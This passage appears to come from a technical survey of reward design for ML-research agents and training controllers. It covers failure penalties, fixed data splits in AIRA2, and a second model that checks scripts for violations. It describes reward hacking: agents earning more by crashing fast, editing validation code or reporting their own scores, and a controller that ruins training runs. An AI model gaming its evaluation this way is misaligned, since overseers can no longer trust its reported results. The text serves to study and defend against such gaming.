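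Leaving the bonuses out has a theoretical drawback, though. Tian and Yang's theorems about finding the highest reward rate assume that the price and the reward include the same terms. With the bonuses in only one of them, the method no longer exactly maximizes reward per second, either with or without the bonuses. For example, the agent learns to prefer script A even though script B earns slightly more total reward per second, at 0.01498 compared with 0.01475.

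#### Failing quickly

A penalty on running time can give an agent a higher reward for broken code than for working code. Suppose the penalty is 0.005 per second and a working script scores 0.7 in 200 seconds. Its reward is then −0.3. If failed scripts scored zero before the penalty, one that crashed immediately would get a reward of about zero. Tian and Yang therefore give every failed script a score of −10 and subtract the penalty for the full time limit. With a limit of 600 seconds, the crashed script would get −13.

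The speedrun's measurement also needs protection, because the agent can edit the validation code in the training script. Tian and Yang fix the validation tokens and require a validation pass every 125 training steps. A second language model checks for violations, and they reject any script that breaks these rules.

#### Results

On the speedrun, the agent's margin below 3.28 was 85.7% larger than the margin of an agent trained on a reward based on total time. Even if the better agent's margin had been the full 0.03, their losses would differ by only about 0.014. The two agents had quite different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the bonuses out of the price. It also uses the same validation loss as the reward, so it doesn't test performance on new text.

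### Fixed data splits in AIRA2

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, protect the measurement by taking it out of the agents' hands. Their system runs several agents in parallel on Kaggle machine-learning competitions and builds new solutions from the best earlier ones. Before the search starts, it divides the labelled data at random into three parts:

- The agents train their models on 80% of the data.
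- A separate program uses another 10% to score each solution and guide the search. The agents see the scores but not the correct answers.
- The last 10% serves only to choose the final solution after the search has ended.

The split stays the same for every solution. For comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran a version in which the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. The table gives the average percentile rank on 30 competitions, where 100 is best.

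| Search time | Fixed splits, scored externally | Scores reported by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |

The version with the fixed evaluation did better at every time point and kept improving after 24 hours, while the other version stalled. Elsewhere, the paper gives the benefit as 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the differences in the table. Either way, the effect is several times the standard errors of about 3.5 to 4.3 points.

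Choosing the final solution by its score on the third part of the data gave almost the same result as choosing it by its score on the search data, and test performance kept rising either way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the decline seen in earlier systems came from inconsistent evaluation, such as lucky splits and faulty scoring code, rather than from memorizing validation data. They caution that overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power.

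Imperfect selection still caused some loss. Picking each final solution by its test score would have raised the average rank by about 4 points, though part of that gain would be luck, because noise also inflates the highest test score.

### What carries back to small controllers

Several of these failures depend on the agent's ability to write code. A controller that sets one number can't rewrite its evaluation or store the answer to a particular validation example. The Quran has about 6,200 verses, so 41 memorized verse numbers hold over 500 bits, while a controller that makes 100 two-way choices can pass on at most 100 bits. Bertran and colleagues' compression test suits an agent's script better than a controller's choices because the script contains more to compress.

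Some remedies also depend on the agent's abilities. A language model can follow an instruction not to game the score, or take into account that a hidden test exists. Guardian's policy network receives four numbers, so a designer can influence it only through its inputs, reward and limits.

Much of AIRA2's gain may not carry over to a small controller either, because such a controller never reports its own score, but the principle of comparing settings on the same data does. The third data split had only a small effect in AIRA2, which is less reassuring for a controller. AIRA2 scores complete solutions, whereas Xu and colleagues' learning-rate controller received about 100 rewards in every training run, giving it many more chances to fit noise.

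The lesson about failing quickly also applies to small controllers, even without a penalty for time. Suppose a controller's reward is the negative validation loss after each of 100 decisions, and the program stops any run whose loss explodes. An ordinary run with a loss of about 2 throughout gets a total reward of −200. If the controller instead raises the learning rate until the loss jumps to 10 at the fifth decision, the total is only −18, because the run ends before more negative rewards are added. Without discounting, the controller therefore gets a higher reward by ruining the training run. The designer can fix this as Tian and Yang did, by penalizing a failed run for all the decisions it skipped. With a loss of 10 for each of the remaining 95 decisions, the ruined run would total −968.
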